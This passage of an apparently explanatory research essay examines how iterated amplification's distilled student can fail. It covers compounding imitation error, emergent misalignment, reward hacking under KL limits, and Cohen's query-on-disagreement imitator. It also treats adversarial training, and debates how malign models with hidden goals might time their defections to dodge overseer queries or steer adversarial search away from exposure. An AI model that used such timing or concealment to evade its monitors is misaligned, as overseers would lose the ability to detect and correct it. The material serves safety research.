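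Angell and colleagues also found that a single answer per request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, choosing the most likely token at every step. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobia, an innocent paraphrase raised another model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. The smallest estimates are less certain because they checked their method against 10,000 plain samples, too few to confirm a probability of one in a million.

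Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30% of about 7,700 paraphrased requests to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were good, but the two parts were alike because they came from a random split of one collection. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test and deployment questions come from the same source, and note that attackers may adapt. Their forecasts also work only if the risk rises steadily towards the worst questions and the start of that rise is visible in the test. This is plausible for a student that occasionally fails to refuse harmful requests. But a student that defects only on a signal missing from every test question could have a p near zero on all of them, leaving no trend to extend. Angell and colleagues' method wouldn't supply the missing signal either, because it estimates the risk on questions developers already have.

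## Questions the overseer never labelled

Forecasts based on test questions work only if later questions come from the same source. In iterated amplification they often won't, partly because of the student's own answers.

### Where unfamiliar questions come from

Users are the most obvious source of unlabelled questions. Suppose the developers collect training questions about buses and trams, and a city then asks about driverless taxis with no fixed stops. The amplified system has never answered a question like this, so the imitation loss doesn't directly constrain the student's answer.

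The next round of amplification also produces unfamiliar questions. The sub-questions in the training data came from a human working with the old version of M. Once M is more capable, the human will give it bigger pieces of each problem, perhaps a whole timetable instead of the travel time between two stops.

M's mistakes also lead to unfamiliar questions. If M wrongly tells the human that a tram line already runs to the hospital, the human may next ask how crowded that line is, which nobody who knew the city would ask. A mistake early in a single answer has the same effect, because each new word depends on the words M has already written. A good teacher rarely makes the student's mistakes, so its answers give the student little practice in recovering from them.

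### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how many mistakes this last problem can cause. They considered a learner that imitates an expert over T steps, such as steering a car in a racing game. If the learner makes mistakes at a rate of e in the situations the expert gets into, its expected number of mistakes over a run can be of order T²e. This is because its first mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, where it may get every remaining step wrong.

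With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10 mistakes per run, whereas 100 unrelated questions would produce only 0.1 mistakes on average. The bound is a little pessimistic, because the learner has a 9.5% chance of making a mistake at some point, and even if it gets everything wrong from then on, it averages about 4.9 mistakes per run.

The remedy is to have the expert label the situations that the learner itself gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a simple way to do this, called DAgger. The learner first trains on the expert's own runs. It then does a run itself, and the expert records what it would have done at each point. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats. Ross and colleagues proved that

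$$J(\text{learner})\le J(\text{expert})+u\,T\,e$$

where J is the total cost of a run and u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.1. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the run however well the expert plays from there, u is about 100 and the bound is 10 again.

The two bounds also define e differently. In the bound of 10, e is the learner's error rate in situations the expert encounters, while in the bound of 0.1 it is the error rate in situations the learner itself encounters. Getting the second rate down to 0.001 could take many more labels, so the remedy doesn't automatically reduce mistakes a hundredfold.

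Developers could use the same remedy in iterated amplification. They would run the new M as a helper, save the sub-questions it receives, have the amplified system answer some of them, and add the answers to the training data. This takes a lot of the human's time, though it would take less if developers collected labels only for sub-questions where M is uncertain.

### When plain imitation is enough

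For years, the quadratic bound was a standard argument against training only on an expert's own runs. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic penalty largely disappears under certain conditions if the learner minimises logarithmic loss, the usual loss for imitation. The old bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead analysed how quickly the chance of leaving the expert's path at any point in a run falls as the learner sees more complete runs.

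Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and one of a finite number K of candidate learners matches it exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's shortfall in total reward after n runs is then at most

$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}$$

where R is the most reward a run can earn. With a million candidates, 10,000 runs, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.014, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the run, but not to its square.

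These results assume that the learner uses the same weights at every step, as language models do. If the expert's behaviour varies, the shortfall is only guaranteed to shrink with the square root of n. Even then, Foster and colleagues proved that having the expert label situations the learner reaches can't improve on plain imitation in general, although it can help a great deal in particular cases. For instance, if an expert's first move is very hard to copy but any first move is easy to correct, a learner with access to the expert can skip copying the first move and learn only the correction.

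Longer runs didn't make the imitators noticeably worse in experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, but they did in a task where the model had to close brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the worse performance to the task itself, because longer strings of brackets need a more complex expert.

The most important condition for distillation is that some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher exactly. A student probably can't meet this condition if it has to do in one call what took the amplified system a thousand. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when a student falls short, and give distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example. They compared the student's and teacher's whole answers using the squared Hellinger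 distance, another measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Even if the best possible student is at a distance of ε², ordinary training can choose one whose distance is of order ε²T, where T is the length of the answer. If ε² is 0.0001 and answers are 1,000 words long, the chosen student's distance could be around 0.1.

Rohatgi and colleagues proved that a learner with unlimited computing power could keep its error from growing with the length of the answer. But in the worst case, no method that adds up a separate loss for each word can do this, even if it collects labels on the student's own text. So when a student can't match its teacher, neither plain imitation nor DAgger guarantees that long answers will be as good as short ones.

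### On-policy distillation as the remedy

On-policy distillation is the modern version of DAgger for language models, and Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, acknowledges that it builds on DAgger. The company started with a small Qwen model that scored 60% on a set of competition mathematics problems after training on 400,000 worked solutions from a stronger model. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. The company extrapolated that reaching 70% by training on more worked solutions would have taken about 2 million of them and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The Qwen team had earlier reported 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning.

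Thinking Machines Lab also shows how a teacher scored a student's wrong answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student's arithmetic didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher penalised the words that began each mistaken step but not the final answer, which was easy to predict from the text before it. A good score late in an answer may therefore mean only that the ending is consistent with the earlier mistakes.

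A more recent comparison makes the advantage of on-policy distillation look much smaller. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) combined the skills of several expert models into a single student that started from the same model as the experts. They compared on-policy distillation with plain training on the experts' successful solutions, tuning each method separately. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain training recovered 98.2% of the experts' improvement on one group of tasks and 99.0% on another. On-policy distillation recovered 97.9% and 99.3%, and used 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours for training.

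Xie and colleagues also repeated four published comparisons that had favoured on-policy distillation. In one, the published scores were 31.2 for on-policy distillation and 25.7 for plain training. With better tuning and filtered data, they were 32.6 and 32.1. The gap also shrank in the other three comparisons.

This is roughly what Foster and colleagues' theory predicts, since a student can match an expert with the same architecture. The methods did differ when the experts had 8 billion parameters and the student only 1.7 billion. On tasks with a long series of actions, such as shopping on a website, plain training recovered 99.3% of the experts' advantage over the untrained student, while on-policy distillation recovered 73.3%. But on other kinds of task, such as mathematics, the student's scores fell by an average of 14.8 points after plain training and only 3.3 after on-policy distillation.

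An amplified system is more like the larger teacher, because it can do things that M can't. If the result carries over, plain imitation would copy the overseer better on the kinds of question the overseer has answered, but do more damage to the student's abilities elsewhere. Developers who see only the first effect would choose plain imitation. These are all measures of skill, however, and Xie and colleagues didn't test whether either method changed what the student was trying to do.

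### Losing competence and changing goals

The theory of compounding error counts departures from the expert and doesn't distinguish malign failures from benign ones, such as writing nonsense about a tram line after a mistake.

The standard demonstration of an agent skilfully pursuing the wrong goal is from 2022, when researchers trained one to collect a coin in CoinRun, a simple platform game. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not. The reward had been correct on every training level. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, but a student that imitated a player on the training levels could fail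 in the same way, since going for the coin and going right lead to the same moves there.

More recent evidence comes from language models trained with supervised fine-tuning, as in plain distillation. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans, while the original model gave none. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

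In that experiment's controls, models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, so training on code wasn't enough to cause the effect. Models also didn't become misaligned when they were trained on the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The models apparently learned from what the answers implied about the assistant's intentions, not just from the answers themselves.

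Askin and colleagues tested how far the effects of such training spread. They crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising), and trained separate models on harmful answers from each of the 12 combinations. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes most answers that are merely incompetent.

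Misalignment spread more easily to new topics than to new tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine tended to tutor badly in finance too, but was less likely to write harmful summaries. However, misalignment spread readily between advice and tutoring, in both directions. The wording of the question also mattered. Open-ended questions about risky decisions left a model more room to give a harmful but coherent answer than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics did.

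Askin and colleagues tested whether this pattern depended on the content of the harmful answers by building an artificial language in which every task had two equally valid rules for answering. They trained a small model from scratch to use the first rule everywhere, then retrained it to use the second rule for one task on one topic. Here too, the second rule spread mainly to similar tasks. Across six tasks, it spread to more topics when the model had originally learned the task well. A more capable student might therefore generalise a bad lesson further, although six tasks in a small model are weak evidence for that.

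For iterated amplification, these results suggest that a fault in one kind of training answer could affect many others. If the human habitually hides doubts when answering sub-questions about cost, the student might learn to hide doubts about safety as well. On-policy distillation wouldn't prevent this, since bad traits pass through it too. Developers might also choose test questions by topic, and so miss a failure that depends on the task.

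The effects of training on good answers also generalize. When Askin and colleagues retrained their misaligned models on good answers from almost any one of the 12 combinations, misalignment fell to nearly zero across all tasks. A good overseer could therefore improve a model's behaviour well beyond the questions it labels.

None of this proves that the models acquired a goal that they plan towards. GPT-4o's answers were misaligned only some of the time, which looks more like an unstable change of character. But its behaviour changed coherently on questions far from its training data, which a loss of competence alone doesn't explain.

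### When the overseer is out of its depth

Having the overseer label previously unlabelled questions helps only if its answers are good. Suppose the amplified system is right about 99% of ordinary transit questions but only 60% of questions about driverless taxis, because the human keeps asking how far people must walk to the nearest stop. With enough labels, a student could match the system perfectly, with a very low imitation loss, and still be wrong about taxis 40% of the time.

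DAgger's guarantee has the same weakness. The factor u is small only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistake. If M has given the human a long, plausible and wrong account of a city's finances, the human may be unable to recover, and asking for their verdict then adds a bad label to the training data.

Something like this may already happen in on-policy distillation. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares how two large teachers predicted the next word after their own reasoning and after reasoning written by a much smaller student. The predictions differed more as the text got longer. Some difference is inevitable because the texts differ, but Wang and colleagues argue that badly flawed reasoning is so unfamiliar to the teacher that the teacher's scores become noise. The teachers also consistently gave the student's words lower probabilities than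 the student did, so their scores mostly discouraged those words without indicating better ones.

Their solution is to detect when the student strays too far, return to the last sound step, and let the teacher continue from there. The student then trains on its own mistake followed by the teacher's correction. This improved results on reasoning tasks by about 3% on average. An amplified system could do the same if the human could find the last sound step, which is harder in an argument about public transport than in a mathematical proof.

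A teacher can also guide a student poorly because it has information the student lacks. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, used a model as its own teacher by giving one copy extra information, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. This is close to what happens in amplification. Across five models trained to reason at length, distillation from the better-informed copy reduced accuracy on competition problems by up to 17% in relative terms. One possible reason is that a teacher that has seen the solution doesn't need to explore and check, so it discourages these steps even though the student needs them. A human who has seen the sub-answers might make the same mistake when judging a student that hasn't.

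In the 2018 discussion of Christiano's question about the smallest circuit, Wei Dai also worried that overseers would themselves face questions too unlike anything they knew. Christiano agreed that this was an additional difficulty, but hoped to keep retraining M. Each version would help choose the next version's training situations and would think at length to produce the answers. If M were aligned on the questions it receives now, it would have a chance of keeping its successor aligned on slightly stranger ones.

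Wei Dai doubted that M could predict those questions well enough, especially if other people were trying to trick it. M would also have to break each new problem into sub-questions it could already answer, without knowing clearly which those were. Christiano replied that M wouldn't need to know exactly what it had trained on. It would only need something, such as a suitable notion of simplicity, that led it back towards questions the human could answer competently. Wei Dai then asked what would happen if M had to go through questions it had never trained on to get there.

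## Asking the overseer when plausible models disagree

A student model may not detect which questions are beyond its training. But if developers train several models on the same answers, those models will often disagree about unfamiliar questions, and the developers can then ask the overseer. This could also catch a model with a goal of its own. If at least one of the models copies the overseer faithfully, it will disagree whenever a bad model gives an answer the overseer would never give.

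### A million predictors

Christiano had considered a version of this before the 2018 exchange. As Yudkowsky described it, developers would train a million predictors, varied enough that at least one had no goal except accurate prediction. They would look for questions where the predictors disagreed, find the true answers, and discard the predictors that did badly. A bad predictor might behave well for a long time before doing badly, so the developers could never stop testing.

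Yudkowsky objected that this would make everything take a million times more computation. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold one was almost hopeless. He had hoped to represent the predictors implicitly, without running each one, but by 2018 he was pessimistic about this, partly because he suspected a million predictors weren't enough. He was more hopeful about verification and ways of looking inside a model.

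Yudkowsky also thought the tests would need far too many samples. Suppose the amplified system sends a quadrillion messages between its members, and a bad predictor can corrupt the result by changing one in a million. It then has to move only a millionth of its probability to false messages, so each test lowers its odds against an honest predictor by a factor of just 1 − 10⁻⁶. After n tests, the factor is

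$$(1-10^{-6})^n\approx e^{-n/10^6}$$

Reaching odds of 1,000 to one takes about 7 million tests. Yudkowsky doubled this to 14 million because a few of the million predictors would gain a thousandfold advantage by luck. Each test takes a day of someone's thought, so 14 million tests would take about 38,000 years of work. He also suspected that every bad predictor might need its own 14 million tests.

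Christiano's best guess was that a small, fixed number of tests per bad predictor would be enough. That seems plausible if developers can test where the predictors disagree strongly. If an honest predictor is certain of the true answer and a bad one gives it 50%, one test halves the bad one's odds. Yudkowsky also saw no way to run the scheme with imperfect imitations. Christiano considered this another tricky but probably solvable mathematical problem.

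### Taking the lowest probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) turned the idea into an algorithm with proofs. Its imitator learns from a demonstrator, which in iterated amplification would be the overseer, and gradually takes over from it. Earlier theory about compounding errors assumed that the learner could start again after a bad run, but this imitator runs only once, without restarts.

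It begins with a list of candidate models of the overseer, each with a prior weight. Whenever the overseer answers a question, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It ranks the models by weight and takes seriously only the leading ones. The n-th model, πₙ, is in this group if

$$w(\pi_n)\ge\alpha\sum_{m\le n}w(\pi_m)$$

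where α is a small threshold that the developers choose. The imitator then gives each possible answer the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder, θ, as its probability of asking the overseer.

Suppose there are three models with weights of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. The second model has 29% of the combined weight of the first two, so it stays in. The third has only 1% of the total, so the imitator ignores it for now. The two leading models predict which transit plan the overseer would recommend:

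| Recommendation | First model | Second model | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trams | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Buses | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A plan rigged for one contractor | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.80, so the imitator asks the overseer 20% of the time. If the first model is exactly right about the overseer, trams are chosen 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 74% of the time instead of 70%, and the rigged plan is never chosen. If the second model had been certain of the rigged plan, all three lowest probabilities would have been zero and the imitator would have had to ask. The overseer's answer would then have eliminated the second model permanently.

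As long as an exact model of the overseer is in the leading group, the imitator never gives an answer a higher probability than the overseer would. If the imitator asks the overseer with probability θ, then counting the overseer's replies, each answer is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the overseer answered every question. These factors multiply over a series of answers, so if θ is 1% on each of 100 questions, any series of answers is at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely. The imitator is therefore close to the overseer only if it rarely needs to ask.

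Cohen and colleagues proved that queries become rare. The expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite, but the imitator can still keep asking for ever at a falling rate. If θ were 1/√t at step t, for example, it would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps. They also proved that the exact model stays in the leading group for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. Setting α to 1% of w therefore leaves at most a 1% chance that it ever drops out. If it stays, events that are unlikely enough with the overseer in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided the world responds to an answer in the same way whoever gave it.

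The proven limit on the probability of bad events is extremely loose. With a prior weight of one in a thousand, an α of 1% of that, two possible answers and 100 steps, an event is guaranteed to have less than a 1% chance under the imitator only if its chance under the overseer is about one in 10 to the power of 158 million. Cohen was 75% confident that such weaknesses came from the proof rather than the algorithm. If the overseer would never do something, the limit on the imitator doing it is zero, apart from the chance of losing the exact model.

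In the paper's toy experiment, the imitator takes over from a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. For each request, the agent decides whether the restaurant should have vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes and an interior worth photographing. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the agent. A client quits if some other set of tastes explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

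That is 1.5% of the steps, but clients make requests on only three-eighths of them, so the imitator asked on about 4% of the steps that required a decision. The experiment shows that the algorithm can work with few questions when the list contains the right model. It doesn't test the algorithm against deception, because every wrong model on the list was wrong about the clients' tastes, and none copied the agent perfectly until a good opportunity to defect arose.

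### The number of queries

Cohen presented the result in the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), where Christiano raised the case of models that do wait. Suppose there are N equally weighted models, one of them honest, and N decisions. On one decision, all the bad models propose the same catastrophic action and only the honest model dissents. On each of the others, a single bad model dissents from the correct answer. Every decision therefore has one dissenter, and the imitator can't tell when it is the honest model, so it has to ask the overseer about all N decisions.

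The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought w was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴ for a model of a real person. Ordinary Bayesian prediction averages over all the models. Its errors grow only with the logarithm of 1/w, but it lacks this protection against a well-timed defection. Cohen agreed that his algorithm could do no better than 1/w in the worst case. The bound in the paper is worse, growing roughly as the fourth power of 1/w.

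Cohen, however, considered the example far-fetched as a description of the whole list, because one paragraph of the overseer's writing would probably rule out at least half of the models that start with more weight than the true one. As long as observations keep ruling out models at this rate, a few of them can replace a great many queries. The remaining models would predict the overseer well, and the number of further queries would depend on how much more weight the malign ones have than the honest one.

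Christiano thought this ratio could be enormous. For models that take a trillion bits to describe, it wouldn't be surprising if the honest one needed 100 bits more than an effective malign one. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit, the malign models could then have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as much weight. At one query per second, 10³⁰ queries would take more than 10²² years.

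Cohen expected the honest model to be simpler. A malign model has to predict what the overseer would say and also decide when to defect, so removing the second part should leave a shorter program. Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole when written out on its own, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. A simple malign reasoner might work out a detailed model of a human that would take many more bits to write down directly, as in the Cartesian-demon argument. He added that if Cohen were right, developers could just use the simplest model that fits the data and wouldn't need the algorithm. Cohen said this was his main view, and that he worked on inner alignment in case it was wrong.

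Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether malign models would spread out their defections. If many of them defect on the same question, one query to the overseer eliminates them all. Cohen argued that some moments are much better for defecting than others, and that a model gains nothing by picking a worse moment just to use up the overseer's time. Christiano replied that a competent model would avoid any moment when the imitator was likely to ask. If there were two billion malign models and developers would answer only a billion queries, there would be some good moments to defect when the imitator didn't ask.

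Cohen answered that the algorithm has no such limit. It queries the overseer whenever any leading model disagrees, so a malign model can defect successfully only if the developers lose patience and raise α. Another participant suggested that a malign model might sacrifice itself if its goals partly overlapped with those of other malign models. Cohen thought few would have enough in common for this. His first answer holds for the algorithm as written, but real developers have limited patience, so the number of queries affects safety as well as cost.

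Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, sketched a rule that needs fewer queries when the overseer always gives the same answer to the same question. It assumes that the true model has a prior weight of at least δ and that all malign models together have a weight of at most ε. For a yes-or-no question, the imitator adds up the prior weights of the surviving models on each side. It answers if one side leads by more than ε, because the malign models can't account for such a lead, or if nothing remains on the other side. Otherwise it asks. The number of queries is roughly

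$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the imitator asks only when the sides are nearly equal, so each query removes about half of that weight. Once the surviving weight falls to about ε, at most ε/δ models remain, and each query removes at least one. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, the total is about 7 + 100 = 107 queries.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries for a perfectly consistent human, and expected something like (ε/δ)² for one whose answers vary. But he gave a significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Kosoy proposed a different prior that would remove the malign models' advantage in simplicity. Christiano found that approach scary, because an attacker might exploit anything the designers got slightly wrong.

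Iterated amplification makes the requirements stricter because each answer depends on many calls. Christiano wanted to keep the chance of a catastrophe below (1 + e) times the overseer's, and thought this would take at least 1/e queries. If that factor compounds over 1,000 calls, the total risk can grow about 21,000-fold with an e of 0.01, or about 2.7-fold with an e of 0.001. The queries would also reduce the speedup from distillation. Even if each call has a 0.1% chance of needing the overseer, about 63% of 1,000-call answers would have to wait for it at least once.

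### Keeping an optimizer close to the overseer

If developers add reinforcement learning to iterated amplification, the lowest-probability rule could make it safer. Cohen and colleagues found in 2024 that a limit on KL divergence is unreliable. The limit fails because an ordinary imitator hasn't seen enough to rule out things the overseer would never do, so it has to give them some probability.

In the transit example, an imitator that takes a weighted average of the two leading models gives the rigged plan a probability of about 0.20 × 0.29/0.99, or 5.9%. If the rigged plan earns the highest reward, an agent can choose it every time with a KL divergence from the imitator of −ln 0.059, or 2.8 nats. That is within a limit of 3 nats, although the agent's KL divergence from an overseer who would never choose the plan is infinite.

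More data doesn't reliably fix this. Any model of the overseer has a variant with one added rule: after the first event of some new kind, do whatever earns the most reward. Until such an event happens, the variant predicts exactly as well as the original. If the rule takes 20 bits to write, the variant keeps about a millionth of the original's weight. The agent can therefore follow the rule after the event for a total penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues. Extra training data helps only by using up the simple kinds of event that haven't happened yet, which happens extremely slowly, according to a proof in the 2024 paper.

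Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive a simulated student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral, which was enough reward for the agent to learn to say nothing so that the student would say nothing too. It did this often when its divergence from the original model, which served as the imitator, was limited to 10 nats over the whole conversation, and more thoroughly when the limit was 20. Most of the divergence came at the start, since silence is easy to predict once it has begun. A limit of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the imitator would show once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent like this even that often. A language model used as a judge preferred the original model's conversations to those of the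 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

Measuring the agent's distance from the lowest probabilities avoids the problem in theory. Those probabilities are never higher than the overseer's own while the exact model is in the leading group, so an agent within 10 nats of them is also within 10 nats of the overseer. The rigged plan would be infinitely far from them. Sometimes no answer would be within the limit, and the agent would have to ask for help. The 2024 paper describes the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It also acknowledges that this would limit what a superhuman agent could achieve.

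### Trained networks instead of a list of models

No computer can keep track of every plausible model of a person, and the 2024 paper reported no known practical approximation. Gradient descent normally produces a single network without comparing it with the alternatives. Hubinger therefore objected at first that the 2021 result had assumed away the inner alignment problem. Rohin Shah pointed out that the list of plausible models could include some with their own goals, and that the algorithm limits what those models can do. Hubinger withdrew the objection but still thought that most of the danger came from the ways gradient descent differs from this careful comparison of models.

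Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting weights, or adding noise to the training. Hubinger expected networks trained by the same method to be highly correlated, and more so as they grow. Some evidence from reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers in reinforcement learning, supports this concern. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that groups of reward models worked better when the models were pretrained with different random seeds than when only their fine-tuning seeds differed. But even the better groups didn't prevent all reward hacking, because their members made similar errors. Iterated amplification could easily have the same problem. If every student starts from M's weights and M has a hidden goal, the students may all agree on the harmful answer.

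The guarantees also require an exact model of the overseer to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many settings. A critic of the approach gave an example of what could go wrong without one. Suppose an honest model is best at predicting the overseer's views on trams, and several malign models are best at predicting the overseer's views on parking. After a long series of questions about parking, the honest model may have too little weight to stay in the leading group. The malign models could then agree on a harmful answer, and nobody would ask the overseer. Cohen hopes that a good approximate model would give similar protection, but the paper doesn't prove this.

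The same critic noted that running N networks takes N times as much compute, and that N may have to be very large. The critic also worried that malign models could control when the system asks for help, for instance by triggering a request just as a self-driving car needs a difficult manoeuvre. Cohen replied that a malign model can do this only once, because the overseer's answer then eliminates it, and that the approach at least reduces inner alignment to the clearer problem of extracting a varied set of models from a neural network.

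Cohen and colleagues describe earlier experiments with simpler versions of this idea. An imitator became more robust by handing control back to the demonstrator when a group of networks disagreed enough. The tasks could restart after a failure, and the experiments didn't test models that were trying to avoid detection.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) applies a related rule to generative models. It treats a response as safe only if several models could have produced it, and gives no response when it can't find enough agreement. This sometimes rejects the best answer, but the paper argues that such losses are unavoidable because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. Its example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that seemed the most elegant option and became a US standard, but years later turned out to contain a deliberate backdoor from the National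 Security Agency. Iterated amplification would risk rejecting good answers in every round, since a new student is useful mainly for answers that the older models couldn't give. To accept those answers, the developers would need several new students, trained differently enough not to share the same fault.

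## Searching for inputs on which the distilled model fails

Comparing several students multiplies the training required, and it reveals a fault only if a question they answer differently happens to come up. Developers could instead search for questions on which a single student fails. Kohli and colleagues (2018) showed that testing a reinforcement learning agent in random situations can miss its failures entirely, sometimes even when the tests use as much computing power as the training did. They proposed searching for failures adversarially instead.

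### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016 Christiano described a general model of the problem, called learning with catastrophes. A catastrophe is an event so bad that developers won't accept it even once, such as a self-driving car speeding through a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. In the model, an agent goes through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. In distillation, an episode can be a single question, and the transcript is the question and the student's answer.

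During training, developers can show any transcript to an oracle, which decides whether it is catastrophic. The transcripts can be invented, so this can start before the agent has acted in the real world. Once deployed, the agent has to act without the oracle because there isn't time to check each action first. Christiano judged a training method by the chance that the agent ever causes a catastrophe and by the reward it earns if it doesn't. An agent that refuses every question never causes a catastrophe, but it earns very little reward. The goal is to earn as much reward as the best available policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

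This approach assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe no matter what happens. One commenter pointed out that no such policy exists if the oracle judges only outcomes, since a bridge may collapse whatever the student recommends. The oracle therefore has to judge decisions. Christiano wanted it to mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a very bad decision in a plausible situation that it should have been able to handle.

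If developers could consult the oracle without limit, they could "harden" the agent before each episode. They would run it in every possible situation, add any catastrophic transcript to its training data with a reward of −1, and start the search again. They would let the agent act only after a complete search found no catastrophic transcripts.

Hardening eventually ends if the agent is a competent learner, because it learns from every catastrophe. Suppose a student approves or rejects transit plans by a majority vote among a million candidate rules, at least one of which never makes a catastrophic decision. Whenever the vote is catastrophic, at least half of the remaining rules voted for it, and the developers discard those rules. They never discard the safe rule, so the number of catastrophes k satisfies

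$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2^k}\ge 1\quad\Rightarrow\quad k\le\log_2 1{,}000{,}000\approx 19.9$$

The student therefore needs at most 19 bad examples to learn to be safe, but finding them is harder. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a complete search of 100-word strings would have to try all 10⁴⁰⁰ of them.

### A game between student and adversary

Christiano's more practical version uses adversarial training, replacing the complete search with an adversary, a second model that learns to cause catastrophes. The two models take turns, with the adversary providing the inputs that would otherwise come from the world. If the student only answers single questions, the adversary writes a question, the student answers it, and the adversary wins if the oracle marks the answer as catastrophic.

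When the adversary wins, the developers add the transcript to the student's training data with a reward of −1 and to the adversary's with a reward of +1, and the count of games goes back to zero. When the adversary loses, it gets a reward of −1. Once the adversary has lost a set number of games in a row, the student can answer a real question.

A good adversary needs far fewer tests than random sampling. By the 3/r rule, developers need about 30 million random questions to catch a failure that occurs once in 10 million. If the adversary can find such a question in one game out of 100, developers need only about 300 games. But if the adversary keeps losing, that shows only that this particular adversary rarely wins. Christiano hoped for an adversary so good that if it couldn't produce a catastrophe, the world couldn't either. He also thought the method had serious problems and wouldn't work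 by itself.

### Why the overseer should run the search

A person could be the oracle for a weak student. A more capable student might propose a transit plan that looks fine to a person but would be disastrous, so Christiano wanted the oracle to be a stronger team of people and AI systems, such as the amplified system. This team is too slow to check every answer after deployment, but during the search it has to judge only the student's answers to the adversary's questions.

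The amplified system could also serve as the adversary. The human might ask one copy of M which kinds of city the training questions left out, ask another which planning mistakes would be irreversible in such cities, and combine the answers into a test question. Christiano thought people had been very pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined testing models much smarter than the testers.

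However, the extra ability comes from M. If M has a hidden goal and the student inherited it, the copies of M could avoid suggesting the questions that would expose it. An adversary built from an unrelated model wouldn't have this conflict of interest, but it might be worse at finding the student's weak points.

### Failures that the search misses

Christiano gave an example of why testing harder may not be enough. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. A search lasting 388 days (2²⁵ seconds) would find about 25 failures. With a thousand times as much computing power, it would find only about ten more. The world is much more complex than any training procedure, so it will probably produce some of the remaining failures.

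Christiano suggested several ways to make the adversary's job easier. One is to let it describe a dangerous input instead of writing it. For instance, an adversary that can't solve a cryptographic puzzle could still describe a question that contains the solution, so that the student's behaviour in that case can be checked. As *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains, Christiano wanted the adversary to easily find a description on which the student behaves unacceptably, if one exists, and wanted the student to still be able to behave acceptably on every allowed description without difficulty. Checking behaviour on an input that nobody can write requires some access to the student's internals.

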